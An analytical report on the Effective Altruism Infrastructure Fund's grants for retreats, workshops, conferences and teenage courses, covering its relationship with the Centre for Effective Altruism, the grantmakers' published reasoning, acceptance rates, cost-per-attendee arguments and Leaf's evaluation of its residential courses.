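# Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund grants for retreats, workshops and community events

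## Who paid for effective altruism events, and how the fund fitted beside CEA

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good, then try to do it through their donations or careers. Most of its effort goes into reducing global poverty, animal suffering and threats to humanity's survival, including those from advanced AI.

The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) pays for the upkeep and growth of the effective altruism movement. EA Funds, a grantmaking organisation, runs it alongside three other funds that support direct work on particular causes. EA Funds' *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* explains "infrastructure" as extra resources and support that multiply the effect of projects already trying to improve the world. This includes research that compares causes, fundraising for charities and running events.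 (The fund used to be called the Effective Altruism Meta Fund, and people in the movement still call this sort of work "meta".) A retreat that turns one student towards a useful career may do far more good than the same money given to a charity, or it may do none. EA Funds more or less concedes this risk when it tells donors who want their money to help others with little ambiguity that they may prefer to give elsewhere.

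Individual donors supply part of the fund's money, and a few large donors have helped cover shortfalls. Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021), who managed the fund at the time, counted $1.4 million in donations from January to November 2021 and expected to grant more than $5 million that year. To narrow the gap, they raised $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, and $699,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2023, Open Philanthropy temporarily added two dollars to every dollar that others gave.

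Fund managers decide which grants to recommend, and most of them work part-time. In February 2024 the whole team was Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds, and Tom Barnes. Later that year, Harri Besceli's *Brief updates on EAIF* described a somewhat larger team, with Parikh as chair, three managers who each worked about five hours a week, and Besceli, who worked about twenty. Excluding Parikh, that adds up to less than one full-time job. By then, Open Philanthropy's employees had stepped down from leading positions at the fund to widen the range of funders. The fund has had little outside scrutiny. Giving What We Can's donation page, *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*, does not list EAIF as a recommended fund because Giving What We Can has examined EA Funds' grantmaking only in animal welfare and catastrophic risk.

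### The kinds of event

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the movement's central organisation, runs or supports the conferences. Other events have had more varied organisers and funders.

| Event | Size and length | Audience | Organiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Global | Usually the largest | People from around the world who are already deeply involved | CEA |
| EAGx | About 200 people or more, typically over two days | Newcomers and committed members, mostly from one region | Local people, with CEA's money, software and advice |
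| EA Summit | Smaller, usually one day | A local community, with easier access | Local people, under lighter CEA oversight |
| Retreat | Often 15 to 40 people, living together for a few days | Members of a group, group organisers, or students with a common interest | A group or small organisation, usually with a subsidy for food and lodging |
| Workshop | One session or a short series on a skill or subject | Varies with the subject | A group, or a teacher it brings in |
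| Summer programme | Weeks rather than days, for a small cohort | Mostly students and people early in their careers, sometimes with a stipend | A group or research organisation |

EAGx and EA Global conferences overlap in size. Ollie, who ran CEA's support for community events, noted that the 2022 EAGx conferences in Oxford and Boston were bigger than EA Global in London had been in 2019. The two differ more clearly in who controls them, since CEA chooses the content and attendees at EA Global, while local organisers do so at an EAGx. Workshops are the most loosely defined category. *Ideas EAIF is excited to receive applications for* describes a series that EAIF funded, planned as five to ten rationality workshops over a year for between 100 and 240 Dutch members. That is about as many people as attend a small EAGx, but spread across separate events.

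### Two funders, 2016 to 2021

CEA has supported EAGx conferences since 2016. In 2018 it added Community Building Grants, which pay the people who run local groups. For the next three years EAIF did not take applications for that kind of work, because CEA already covered it.

On 12 May 2021, CEA narrowed Community Building Grants to 16 cities and countries and 17 universities, and asked EAIF to assess organisers everywhere else. CEA could have hired more staff and continued assessing all organisers, but it preferred a more focused programme. EAIF would usually ask CEA's opinion of applicants, then make its own decisions.

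The handover covered organisers' pay, but CEA continued to pay the running costs of groups in all locations through Group Support Funding. *Important announcement for groups*, a CEA notice from 2025, lists snacks, books and room bookings as the most common expenses. In 2021, Daniel and colleagues told groups that they could also apply for Group Support Funding for specific projects, such as retreats or fellowships, so a local group could ask CEA to fund a cheap weekend away.

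The boundary was never strict. In the same months, EAIF gave the Cambridge group $50,450 to pay ten fellows on a summer research programme about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster). Such a programme is an event in the broad sense, though it costs much more than snacks and room hire.

### CEA enters small events, and leaves again

At the start of 2022, CEA extended its support from EAGx to other events that members wanted to run, through the Community Events Programme. Ollie said its main aim was to greatly increase the number of good events, with a secondary hope that CEA would learn something for its own conferences and retreats. The programme offered organisers flexible funding, payment for their time, advice, and free use of the software CEA used for admissions and networking. For small retreats, though, CEA acted more as a grantmaker than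 as an adviser. By about the middle of the year, ten community events had taken place in seven countries with CEA's support.

Most of the grants outside EAGx went to small retreats for groups, particularly in places far from the movement's main hubs. These included a retreat for group leaders from Australia and New Zealand, a summit for African organisers in Cape Town, and a student retreat on AI governance. For students and organisers who wanted to run a retreat, 2022 was probably the easiest year yet to get funding, because CEA had two pots of money for retreats and EAIF was a third possible source.

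In August 2022 EAIF stopped accepting applications from most university groups and sent them to Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship, which paid for organisers' time and group expenses, or to CEA. Max Daniel and Emma Williamson, who drafted the explanation, gave two main reasons. They thought student organisers had an outsized effect on the movement's culture, so the decisions should be made by a funder with time to think about strategy, which EAIF lacked. The fund had also been short of staff for months. They expected Open Philanthropy to be somewhat stricter, with an acceptance rate of about 68% for such groups against just under 85% at EAIF. They thought this was probably right, but said they were partly deferring to Open Philanthropy's judgement. They also saw a drawback in having one funder make more of the decisions, since its mistakes would then be in the same direction.

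Despite the withdrawal, EAIF remained open to projects spanning several universities, such as retreats, programmes and residencies. It also remained willing to fund outside organisations that support student groups, such as the Global Challenges Project. From then on, a retreat for one university group's members was for CEA or Open Philanthropy to fund, while one that drew students from several universities could still get money from EAIF. The student events in EAIF's later records are therefore mostly multi-university ones, and the records omit much of what student groups did with money from other funders.

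In mid-2023 CEA began to wind down the small-event grants and kept EAGx. It gave several reasons:

- Its own comparison had found EAGx conferences more cost-effective than the retreats it had funded.
- There was less money. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, had gone bankrupt in November 2022, and CEA now had to set a higher bar for any grant.
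- Other funders would still consider events. CEA named EAIF, its own groups team and Open Philanthropy.
- CEA had become more interested in events devoted to a single cause, above all the reduction of existential risk, and wanted to expand its work on those.
- A grant for one event was hard to judge on its own.

CEA called the last of these minor. When an organisation that already had general funding applied for extra money to run a retreat, CEA had to contact its main funder and ask whether the retreat was the best use of additional money at that organisation. CEA came to think, though not strongly, that a grantmaker learns more by assessing the organisation as a whole. EAIF faces the same difficulty whenever it considers a single retreat from an established group.

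CEA added that the decision did not mean the events had failed. Several had led to good outcomes for attendees, and some were the first of their kind in their regions. The appeal to other funders looks weaker in hindsight, because EAIF's grants for all purposes came to $1.4 million in 2024, under a third of what its managers had expected to give in 2021. A retreat organiser whom CEA turned away in 2023 could still apply to EAIF, but it was a small fund with part-time staff and many other things to pay for.

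CEA later returned to small events by supporting EA Summits. Its events team began doing so after further cost-effectiveness modelling, according to CEA's *Run an EAGx or EA Summit*. There were three summits in 2024 and nine in 2025. A one-day summit needs no overnight accommodation and less oversight from CEA than an EAGx.

### The fund moves into CEA

EA Funds and CEA were a single project from 2017 to 2020, then separate projects of the same charity, Effective Ventures. On 30 April 2025 their leaders announced that the two would become one project again. The merger took effect on 1 July 2025, still inside Effective Ventures because CEA's departure from that charity had taken longer than planned.

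CEA, which runs EA Global and supports EAGx and the summits, therefore now also houses EAIF, the fund that pays for alternatives to them. A retreat organiser who thinks CEA overvalues conferences is still applying to part of CEA when they apply to EAIF.

Parikh and CEA's two leaders, Zach Robinson and Oscar Howie, set out the terms in *EA Funds and CEA are merging*. Each fund's managers still recommend its grants. CEA reviews the recommendations, including for due diligence and legal compliance, much as Effective Ventures did before. Money given to a fund stays in that fund, and EA Funds will not make grants towards CEA's operating costs. This last promise is a change, because EAIF had previously given CEA money for both general operations and Community Building Grants, according to an EA Funds help page. Open Philanthropy paid for EA Funds' operations but no longer for its grants. It was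 also a major funder of CEA, and its *Centre for Effective Altruism General Support* (2024) records a grant of $8,951,781.

These rules stop CEA from spending the fund's money on itself, but they do less to prevent bias in grantmakers' judgement. Parikh and colleagues accept that grantmakers inside CEA may have a bias towards its interests that nobody can entirely remove, and that the merger could make it harder for projects that "compete" with CEA to find money. They reply that CEA's purpose is to improve the world, not to protect its own programmes. This sounds sincere, but it only describes an intention, and they offer no outside check. CEA has since added that the fund's value lies partly in supporting work that CEA would not put first itself. It has not said whether that includes retreats.

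The fund gave out more money in 2025, the year of the merger, than in 2024, when it made 40 grants worth $1.4 million. Besceli (2025) reported in *Marginal Funding at EAIF* that by late November 2025 it had made 34 grants that year, worth $2.4 million, and he expected the total to reach $2.8 million by the end of December. The average grant thus roughly doubled, from about $35,000 to about $70,000. The fund held $1.3 million at that point and needed to raise another $1.9 million to keep up the same pace through 2026. Besceli also broke down the 2024 grants by type of project, with $375,700 going to groups and $86,574 to community building for particular causes or careers, but he didn't list events separately.

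Besceli and Jamie Harris were the two managers at that date. Besceli had run Community Building Grants at CEA from 2018 to 2021, so the two organisations had staff as well as applicants in common well before they merged. In *Building sustainable momentum*, their report on 2025, Zach Robinson and Oscar Howie (2026) described EAIF as in "maintenance mode" until it had a full-time leader. CEA began looking for one in the spring of 2026. Its job advertisement, *Head of the EA Infrastructure Fund*, leaves the new head to work out which grants the fund should favour and where it should stand among other funders. The vacancy was still on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board in November 2026.

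Whoever takes the post will also oversee Community Building Grants. In March 2026 CEA announced in *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program* (2026) that EA Funds would take over evaluating those grants later in the year. The money from Coefficient Giving stays separate from EAIF's, and the programme remains closed to new applicants. The move partly reverses the 2021 arrangement, in which CEA and EAIF split the paid organisers between them. CEA's explanation also shows that it looks for programmes that can be copied from place to place. It said EAGx had grown well because organisers could follow a standard model, whereas the best groups all worked differently. Because of the move, the retreat that CEA had held for the organisers it funded will not continue in its existing form, but a broader event, independent of CEA, is due to replace it.

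EA Funds closed its Long-Term Future Fund and in August 2026 opened a Transformative AI Fund, which gave events about AI safety another possible funder. The new fund's scope includes "field-building", the work of bringing people into a field and supporting them there, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. EAIF had been moving away from single causes since December 2023, when it announced a plan to concentrate on effective altruism's general principles. A retreat for newcomers to AI safety would now seem to fit the new fund at least as well as EAIF.

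EAIF's public reporting has fallen behind these changes. In November 2025 Besceli promised that within a few months the fund would publish a general update and a payout report, which lists grants and gives reasons for some of them. The latest payout report that EA Funds lists is from the second quarter of 2024, a year before the merger.

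## The reasons the fund published for its event grants

EAIF's managers wrote several paragraphs about some grants in their payout reports and a single line about others. The fullest report, EA Infrastructure Fund (2021), came out in May 2021, soon after a new committee took over. The next, by Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, covered the last four months of 2021 and explained that the managers had cut back because writing up old grants took time away from new ones. Barnes and Zhang (2023), published in June 2023, covered the next year and a half, and Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), published in March 2024, covered the nine and a half months after that.

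The main grants for events, or for people to run them, were these:

| Report period | Event | Amount | Evaluator | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | Summer in Oxford for university group organisers | $55,200 | Buck Shlegeris | Organisers would learn from one another |
| Early 2021 | Course for talented teenagers, probably with a larger in-person event | $41,868 | Shlegeris | Cheaper than reaching university students, and better in some ways |
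| Early 2021 | Alex Barry's time, partly for an "unconference" (attendees set the programme) for student group leaders | $11,066 | Shlegeris | Barry had run such events before, and they seemed valuable |
| Early 2021 | Workshops for civil servants at the Dutch foreign ministry | $17,411 | Max Daniel | Fairly cheap way to reach a valuable audience |
| May–Aug 2021 | Jake McKinnon's stay at the Oxford programme | $25,000 | Shlegeris | Strong record of helping organisers understand the movement's ideas |
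| May–Aug 2021 | Cambridge summer research fellowship | $50,450 | Shlegeris | Seemed to have gone well |
| May–Aug 2021 | Outreach to 16- to 18-year-olds, including an October course | $79,057 in two grants | Shlegeris | Promising audience and a strong organiser |
| May–Aug 2021 | Seven weeks of social events at one Oxford venue | $31,000 | Chi Nguyen | Test whether a shared venue builds community |
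| May–Aug 2021 | Final meeting of a course for African university students, and the organiser's pay | $5,000 | Shlegeris | None |
| Sept–Dec 2021 | Retreat for intro fellows from four Pennsylvania colleges | $8,075 | Shlegeris and Emma Williamson | None |
| Sept–Dec 2021 | Supplies, including COVID tests, for a retreat after EA Global London | $5,000 | Daniel | None |
| Sept–Dec 2021 | Ten weeks' funding for a start-up to handle event logistics | $49,100 | Daniel | None |
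| Sept–Dec 2021 | Online meetups for people who had taken the October course | $5,400 | Daniel | None, beyond exploring whether the course could continue |
| Jan 2022–June 2023 | One-day conference for school pupils in Birmingham | $10,000 | Tom Barnes | Good plans, strong references, low cost |
| Jan 2022–June 2023 | EU technology policy fellowship, including a retreat | $114,411 | Michelle Hutchinson | Three of five earlier fellows had found permanent policy jobs |
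| June 2023–March 2024 | EA Sweden's national conference | $9,218 | Not named | Very low cost per attendee |

The managers gave no reason for funding either of the two retreats in late 2021, which are the closest match to the small residential events that CEA was about to start supporting. The Pennsylvania retreat brought together people from the University of Pennsylvania, Swarthmore, Haverford and Bryn Mawr who had taken an introductory course, and the public description includes little else. The start-up, run by Leilani Bellamy and Lenny McCline, was to be a "one-stop-shop" for other organisations' events. Its grant was about six times the size of the Pennsylvania one, but the managers explained it no more fully.

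Some grants covered events as part of a wider budget. Daniel and colleagues recorded that the student group at UCLA received $42,478 over two terms for workshops, weekly dinners and much else. Two organisers in Canberra received $15,000 to run their university group and prepare for an EAGx there. Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start charities, received $300,000 for its 2022 programme, more than any event in the table received.

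EAIF published the least reasoning about its grants from 2022, when retreat money was probably easiest to get. It recommended 264 grants worth about $11.3 million that year, but Barnes and Zhang highlighted only grants from 2023, which they thought better represented the fund's standards after FTX collapsed.

When the managers gave reasons, they wrote more about the organisers than about the event. Shlegeris called Zakee Ulhaq, who ran the course for teenagers, a good but not perfect fit, with teaching experience and a technical background. Ulhaq also had an unusual way to reach teenagers, through a tutoring business whose pupils mostly had grades in about the top 1% of their year. The EA Infrastructure Fund added that about a quarter of a large sample of committed members had first heard of effective altruism at 18 or younger.

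Shlegeris thought the grant would probably be worthwhile even if the project largely failed, because Ulhaq would learn this kind of work. Barnes and Zhang made a similar point about Birmingham. The organisers there were young and had little track record, and there was a decent chance that the vast majority of pupils would never go on to more impactful careers. EAIF still gave almost twice the $5,025 requested, partly because the experience would be good for the organisers. This reasoning seems sensible for a risky $10,000 grant, but it leaves very little that could count against the grant afterwards.

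Hutchinson had stronger evidence for the EU fellowship, because she could cite jobs that earlier participants had found. But she was arguing for the whole eight-month programme, and most of the money paid for placements at think tanks. She gave no separate reason for the retreat. The managers disagreed about how much to worry that the fellowship would draw people away from US policy work, which might matter more.

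An earlier grant of $13,000 had helped the team behind the Dutch workshops recruit 35 civil servants, and the ministry was paying the rest of the budget. Daniel still wanted to assess the workshops' impact and the team's grasp of the relevant research before giving the team any more money.

### The Oxford summer programme

The $55,200 went to Emma Abele and James Aung, who had led two of the movement's most successful student groups, at Brown and Oxford. It paid for travel and stipends so that about ten people who worked on student groups could live together in Oxford over the summer. A separate $84,000 grant paid Abele, Aung and two part-time colleagues for a year of wider work on student groups.

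In the EA Infrastructure Fund's May 2021 report, Shlegeris gave two reasons for funding the summer programme. He thought the participants were dedicated and competent, and would benefit from knowing each other better and exchanging ideas. A few of them came from groups that weren't yet well established, which he thought were "noticeably more likely to go well" if their organisers spent the summer with experienced ones.

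He recorded no doubts about the programme, but before renewing the team's main grant, he planned to try to find out whether people who ran student groups had found the team particularly helpful and whether its materials were good. CEA was building up similar support at the time, but Shlegeris thought the work important enough for several teams to attempt at once.

The team received another $105,318 later in 2021, when it was called the Student Career Team. About $10,000 of this covered an overrun on the Oxford programme, according to Daniel and colleagues, and the rest paid for the team to expand. Including McKinnon's $25,000, the programme cost EAIF about $90,000. That is roughly $9,000 for each of the ten or so original participants, excluding Abele's and Aung's salaries, which is more than the fund spent on the whole Pennsylvania retreat.

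When Shlegeris approved the extra money, he wrote that there was "solid evidence" the summer programme had produced a lot of value. The team later became the Global Challenges Project and received a further $174,000. By the time of the report on late 2021, EAIF had awarded the team a total of $418,518. In that report, Daniel and colleagues wrote that Shlegeris said the programme seemed to have been very valuable and praised the team's thinking about strategy.

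Shlegeris did not say what the evidence was. His claim about the less established groups was unusually easy to check, since EAIF could have waited a year and compared them with similar groups that sent nobody to Oxford. Neither of the later reports contains such a comparison, or any answers from organisers about whether the team had helped them. He had also chosen the programme himself, so he was judging his own decision. He may well have been right, but a donor reading the reports would have to take his word for it.

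### EA Sweden's conference

EA Sweden's grant was for a three-day annual conference for 100 people, modelled on EAGx. Zhang and colleagues thought well of the group's earlier projects, but their case was mostly a comparison of costs:

1. The conference cost $92 per attendee, including food.
2. EA Global costs far more per attendee.
3. Even if the Swedish event was of lower quality and did less for each person, funding it was much better value than giving a little more to CEA.
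4. The last grants that EAIF can afford to make are probably not much better value than giving that money to CEA.
5. So the conference was a good use of EAIF's money.

They gave no figure for EA Global, so this comparison uses a round number of $1,500 per attendee. The Swedish conference is then better value if its average attendee gains more than 92/1,500, or about 6%, of what someone gains at EA Global. For someone who would make ten useful contacts at EA Global, one in Sweden would be enough.

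The $92 is the least secure number in the argument because it is just the grant divided by 100. It equals the full cost only if nobody else paid for anything, which Zhang and colleagues don't address. That is about $31 per person per day for food, venue and everything else, so attendees, volunteers or another funder probably bore some of the cost. If EAIF paid half, the full cost was $184 and the hurdle rises to 12%. If it paid a quarter, the hurdle is 25%. It is reasonable for a funder to count only its own spending, but then it should claim only the benefit that its share made possible.

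The average cost of EA Global is also the wrong comparison for an extra donation to CEA. Once CEA has hired a venue and staff, one more attendee may cost much less than $1,500. If one more attendee cost $500, the hurdle would be 18%, or 37% if EAIF also paid only half of the Swedish costs. CEA also has several other programmes, so it might not spend the extra money on EA Global. The third premise therefore depends on what CEA would do with the money, which can't be inferred from the price of a conference place.

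Neither cost includes attendees' time. In discussing a subsidised office in Amsterdam, Zhang and colleagues described a model that valued an hour of work there at €50. At that rate, three eight-hour days are worth €1,200, or roughly $1,300. If EA Global takes as long, adding this amount to the cost of both conferences means a Swedish attendee must gain about half as much as someone at EA Global. This is probably too harsh, because few people give up such valuable work for a conference, especially at a weekend. Still, the time could easily be worth more than the grant.

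The fourth premise is a judgement with no published support. The argument would also justify funding almost any cheap event. A talk costing $5 per person, for example, would need to provide only 0.3% of EA Global's benefit per attendee. The managers allowed that the Swedish event might benefit each person less than EA Global did, but they published no estimate of its benefit.

The grant still looks reasonable because EAIF was risking less than $10,000 on a group it knew, and the threshold the grant has to meet is not very high under most of these changes. The argument would be much less convincing as a general rule for choosing between conferences and retreats.

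### How hard it was to get a grant

Events compete with everything else that EAIF might fund, and the fund hasn't published a separate acceptance rate for them. The overall rate fell a long way after 2021:

| Period | Acceptance rate | Left out of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | 43% (25 of 58) | Desk rejections |
| May–August 2021 | 71% | Desk rejections and withdrawn applications |
| September–December 2021 | 78.5% | Desk rejections, withdrawn applications and those funded by others |
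| 2022 | 51% (264 of 518) | Desk rejections |
| January–early June 2023 | 43% (83 of 194) | Desk rejections and undecided applications |
| Mid-June 2023–March 2024 | 28.3% (49 of 173) | Desk rejections |

The counts in the first row come from *The EA Infrastructure Fund also has $1.2–$4 million in room for more*. A desk rejection is a quick refusal without a full evaluation.

Daniel and colleagues defined the 78.5% rate as the number of grants made divided by the number of applications rejected. Taken literally, this means EAIF accepted only 44% of the applications it decided. They more likely meant to divide by all decided applications. They put the rate for the next four months at just under 71%, which fits a year that ended at 51% as university groups left and money became scarce. On the literal reading, EAIF would have accepted only about 42% in those four months and a larger share later,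 which is hard to believe.

The rate comparable to 78.5% is therefore 28.3%. Zhang and colleagues also gave a rate of 18.4%, but that includes desk rejections. Desk rejections rose from 13% of applications in 2022 to 35% in the latest period, so the fall from 78.5% to 28.3% may understate how much harder it had become to get a grant. But part of the fall reflects a change in who applied. University groups made up an unusually large share of applications in late 2021 and had a high success rate, and by 2023 EAIF had sent most of them elsewhere.

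A lack of cash doesn't fully explain the later strictness. EAIF had about $2.3 million in reserve in spring 2024, well above the $1.4 million it had paid out over the previous nine and a half months. Its managers had long been unsure how good a project needed to be to get a grant. Daniel wrote in 2021 that he could imagine a reasonable strategy in which the fund made fewer than five grants in a round, instead of about 25.

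Linchuan Zhang tried to make the standard more concrete for donors in October 2023. The EA Infrastructure Fund's *What do Marginal Grants at EAIF Look Like?* lists 15 invented grants, blended from real ones, and sorts them by how much EAIF would have to raise over six months before it could afford them. None is for a retreat or a conference. The nearest examples are:

- $6,000 for a biology PhD student to attend a month-long programme at a US think tank, which EAIF might fund even if it raised only $100,000
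- $40,000 to arrange housing for 15 students on summer internships, if it raised $5 million
- $120,000 for an open-source alternative to Swapcard, an app for conferences, if it raised $10 million

EAIF actually granted about $0.9 million per six months from mid-2023 to March 2024. At that rate, the student housing and the conference software would probably not have been funded. The 15 examples are weak evidence about retreats, because retreats could be missing by chance and Zhang admitted to knowing EAIF less well than its sister fund, the Long-Term Future Fund.

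Barnes gave a more direct reason to expect fewer in-person events when money is short. In 2023 he assessed a $52,500 grant for an organiser to support EA Anywhere, an online group. Barnes and Zhang reported his argument that online groups are much cheaper and that the savings probably outweigh what people lose by not meeting in person. The organiser was also working on EAGx conferences, so EAIF paid for the online work and left the conferences to CEA.

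In November 2024, the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) told donors in *EAIF isn't currently funding constrained* that it might lower the standard. According to Giving What We Can, EAIF reported in early 2025 that funding had become a constraint again.

### What the managers published about results

A commenter on the May 2021 report asked whether EAIF would publish updates on its grants after six or twelve months. Hutchinson replied that there were no set plans. In the same discussion, Jonas Vollmer, the fund's temporary chair, said it would probably do two kinds of review. The managers might do a private one later that year to improve their own decisions. A public one for donors would probably have to wait, and would look especially for the biggest successes. Because of that focus, the public review would have shown little about how a typical retreat turned out, even if EAIF had published it.

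EAIF funded one outside evaluation, giving the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute $1,700 towards Nuño Sempere's assessment of an online effective altruism encyclopedia that the fund had supported. Daniel and colleagues said they would be interested in funding similar evaluations of other projects, but they did not mention any evaluation of an event.

The managers sometimes reported what happened after a grant. Barnes and Zhang wrote that someone who had received $15,500 to move from a PhD into a biosecurity career had instead decided to finish the PhD, and would return $5,500. They said only that pupils at the Birmingham conference had met for a day to discuss important causes and careers, and didn't say how many came or what any of them did next. Shlegeris said he had seen survey data on the Cambridge fellowship and had formed his own impression of the fellows, but he gave no survey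 results.

The published reasons are good evidence of what the managers believed about an event when they funded it, but they can't show whether the students in Pennsylvania or the attendees in Sweden later did anything differently.

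## What the grant records show about students, teenagers and AI safety newcomers

The payout reports explain only some of EAIF's event grants. The main record of the others is EA Funds' *Grants Database*, a public list of 1,591 grants that its four funds recommended between 2017 and 2025. Each entry gives the recipient, amount, date and a short description, but usually no reason for the grant. Among 31 EAIF entries from April to December 2023, the longest description is 23 words.

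An entry in the database shows that EAIF approved a grant, not that an event took place. Zhang and colleagues reported that EAIF recommended $1,697,882 between mid-June 2023 and March 2024 but paid out only $1,386,854, with some approved grants still awaiting due diligence. The database also leaves out confidential grants, though there was only one in that period, for $2,500. Anonymous grants are a bigger obstacle, because people outside the fund can't ask an unnamed organiser how a retreat went. Eight recipients asked EAIF to withhold their names, and together they received $521,206, more than a third of the money paid out.

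The events are also hard to find. The batch of 31 includes four grants for events or for work at them, but only one description contains an obvious search term such as "retreat", "workshop", "camp" or "conference". That grant was $925 to help with an academic conference on AI agents. The others were $16,627 for a machine-learning course in Oxford, $1,800 for outreach at the European Forum Alpbach in Austria, and $1,000 for rationality meetups in New York. The four make up about 3% of the money in the batch, but the true share is probably higher because some salaries also paid for events. For example, an organiser in Barcelona received $5,622 to build the community there through regular meetings and outreach events.

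Copies of the database are easier to search but less reliable. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley’s EA group & new AI Safety group 22-23 funding* lists a grant under CEA, although its notes attribute the money to EAIF. The wiki also has duplicates, doubtful dates and some descriptions that don't match their grants.

These are the clearest event grants, by audience. The first four amounts come from copies of the database, and EAIF's published explanations don't confirm them.

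| Audience | Event | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| University students | Retreat for London intro fellows | $24,827 |
| University students | New York training weekend for college organisers | $3,422 |
| Teenagers | One-week residential course for ages 16 to 18 | $243,000 |
| Teenagers | Summer camp in Maine for about 60 students aged 13 to 18 and their families | $300,000 |
| AI safety researchers | Machine-learning course in Oxford | $16,627 |
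| People interested in rationality | Meetups in New York | $1,000 |
| Community builders | Multinational strategy retreat | Not given |

### University students

The London retreat cost EAIF about three times as much as the one for intro fellows in Pennsylvania. The entry doesn't list the number of attendees. If it was a typical retreat of 15 to 40 people, EAIF paid about $620 to $1,660 per person.

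What the London and New York grants achieved is unclear. The London retreat would be hard to evaluate even with a good survey, because its attendees had also taken an intro fellowship lasting several weeks. If some of them later changed careers, the fellowship might be the main reason. EAIF would need to compare them with people who took the same fellowship but did not go on the retreat, ideally because it was full.

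The New York weekend was cheap enough that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) might have paid for it as an ordinary group expense. CEA's Group Support Funding usually comes to between $2,000 and $8,000 a year for each group, according to a funding page it last updated in January 2025. There is no fixed limit, but the London retreat alone cost more than three times the top of that range. Groups with an urgent expense could also ask for up to $5,000 through a faster scheme.

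### Teenagers

The two grants for teenagers total $543,000, about 19 times as much as the two for university students. The largest event grants in these records therefore went to a group that most descriptions of the movement's retreats barely mention. The difference doesn't show that EAIF preferred younger people, since CEA and Open Philanthropy were paying for many of the student events.

The Maine camp works out to $5,000 per student. The cost per person would be lower with families included, perhaps $2,500 if each student brought one parent. The public record doesn't show whether the camp took place or what became of the students.

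The $243,000 grant was probably for Leaf, a British organisation that introduces able teenagers to ways of doing good. Leaf ran one-week residential courses for the age group the grant was meant for, and EAIF was its main funder, but Leaf's public account of its programmes doesn't mention the amount. Jamie Harris, Leaf's managing director and later an EAIF manager, described Leaf's results in *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* (2024).

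Leaf's first residential took place in October 2021, before Harris took over, and seems to be the October course that Shlegeris had funded. The organisers contacted about 200 schools, received about 70 applications and offered 16 places. All 16 students came, which surprised Harris, who had expected about half to drop out because the course was free. In *7 essays on Building a Better Future*, Harris (2022) put the number of participants at 15 and said that the essay competition held afterwards drew seven entries. The turnout and the optional essays show that students were interested, but they are weak evidence about the students' later choices.

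The second residential, in August 2022, drew 174 applicants. Participants seemed to change their views about which problems were most important, and a few stayed involved in ways Harris hadn't expected. But Harris found the participants' longer-term involvement disappointing.

Leaf received 755 applications for its third course, in August 2023, and Harris tried several changes to make the week more useful to each participant. Harris had described it in *Staff and mentors needed for Leaf programmes* as a chance to explore ambitious aims such as preventing human extinction. Harris and Michael Noetel also tested the course's effects more carefully than Leaf had before. They compared the students Leaf had accepted with those it had narrowly rejected, three months after the course, and adjusted statistically for differences between the two groups.

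The results were again disappointing, with some evidence of positive changes but less than Harris thought justified the cost. He guessed that the 2023 course was only about a third as cost-effective as the 2022 one, despite better applicants and more experience. He stopped planning residentials indefinitely.

This is the best evidence available about a type of event that EAIF funded. Leaf did not assign students to the two groups at random, but the likely bias makes the result more convincing. The accepted students had looked slightly more promising from the start, which should have made the course appear better than it was. Harris also had good reason to want a positive result. But the comparison covered only three months, so it could have missed effects on university or career choices made a year later. It also tested only one week-long course for school pupils, so it doesn't show whether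 a weekend for university organisers works.

Online courses gave Harris a cheaper alternative. In a pilot in late 2023, students changed their university and career plans about as often as those at the summer residential, and reported a larger increase in interest in effective altruism. The next online courses, in early 2024, drew 1,563 applications and cost about £30,000, or about £250 for each student who completed a course at the highest level of engagement. For the price of one student's place in Maine, Leaf could have put about 15 students through an online course at that level. The changes in plans are self-reported, and the pilot had no comparison group like the one for the 2023 residential, but the residential would still have needed much larger effects to justify its extra cost.

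Recruiting people this young also carries risks that a cost estimate doesn't include. A 16-year-old has less experience to draw on when judging a persuasive argument, and may hear few opposing views during a week away with older enthusiasts. After the 2022 residential, Harris found anecdotal evidence that some concerns about outreach to school pupils had come true "to some extent", including signs that participants felt overwhelmed.

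He defended going ahead by arguing that teenagers are already choosing degrees, internships and problems to learn about, often under the influence of family or status, and that schools give them little help to consider how they could do good. This is a good argument for offering them advice, but a less convincing one for advice from a movement that may hope to recruit them, especially if they don't know that when they apply. *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* (2023) found that Leaf itself was one of the most common ways that students offered places that year had first or mainly heard of effective altruism. Leaf's landing pages did not discuss the movement, though its "About" page and list of common questions did.

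Some parents evidently approved of the online courses, since they donated £5,600 to them in early 2024. Harris expected such donations to cover 10% to 40% of the financial costs in future. But parents who donate are probably the happiest ones, so the donations don't resolve the concern about students who felt overwhelmed.

### Newcomers to AI safety

EAIF's records contain very few events for people new to AI safety. The closest is the machine-learning course in Oxford, a small version of a bootcamp called MLAB, but it was for "promising existing AI safety researchers". The $925 conference grant concerned AI, but the conference covered the whole field of software agents. One of Leaf's courses, "Dilemmas and Dangers in AI", was for newcomers, and 68% of its students signed up for another course, but it was held online rather than in person.

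Most of the other money connected with AI safety went to groups. UC Berkeley's effective altruism group and its new AI safety group received $39,000 for food, marketing and the lead organiser's salary in 2022–23, according to Longterm Wiki. An organiser in Serbia received $79,500 to run and expand a national group, partly in the hope that it would help with AI safety and biosecurity. Both grants may have paid for some events, but counting either as an event grant would greatly exaggerate EAIF's spending on events.

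EAIF's plan of December 2023 made it less likely to fund this kind of work. Zhang and colleagues described a tentative move to "Principles-First EA", under which the fund would favour three sorts of project:

- research that compares causes
- communities built around helping others impartially and on a large scale, whatever the cause
- tools and institutions that help people reason well

The fund would be less inclined to support movement-building for a single cause. A retreat on how to compare AI safety with global health would still fit, but one that helped computer science students find jobs in AI safety would be less likely to get funding, even if it was better run.

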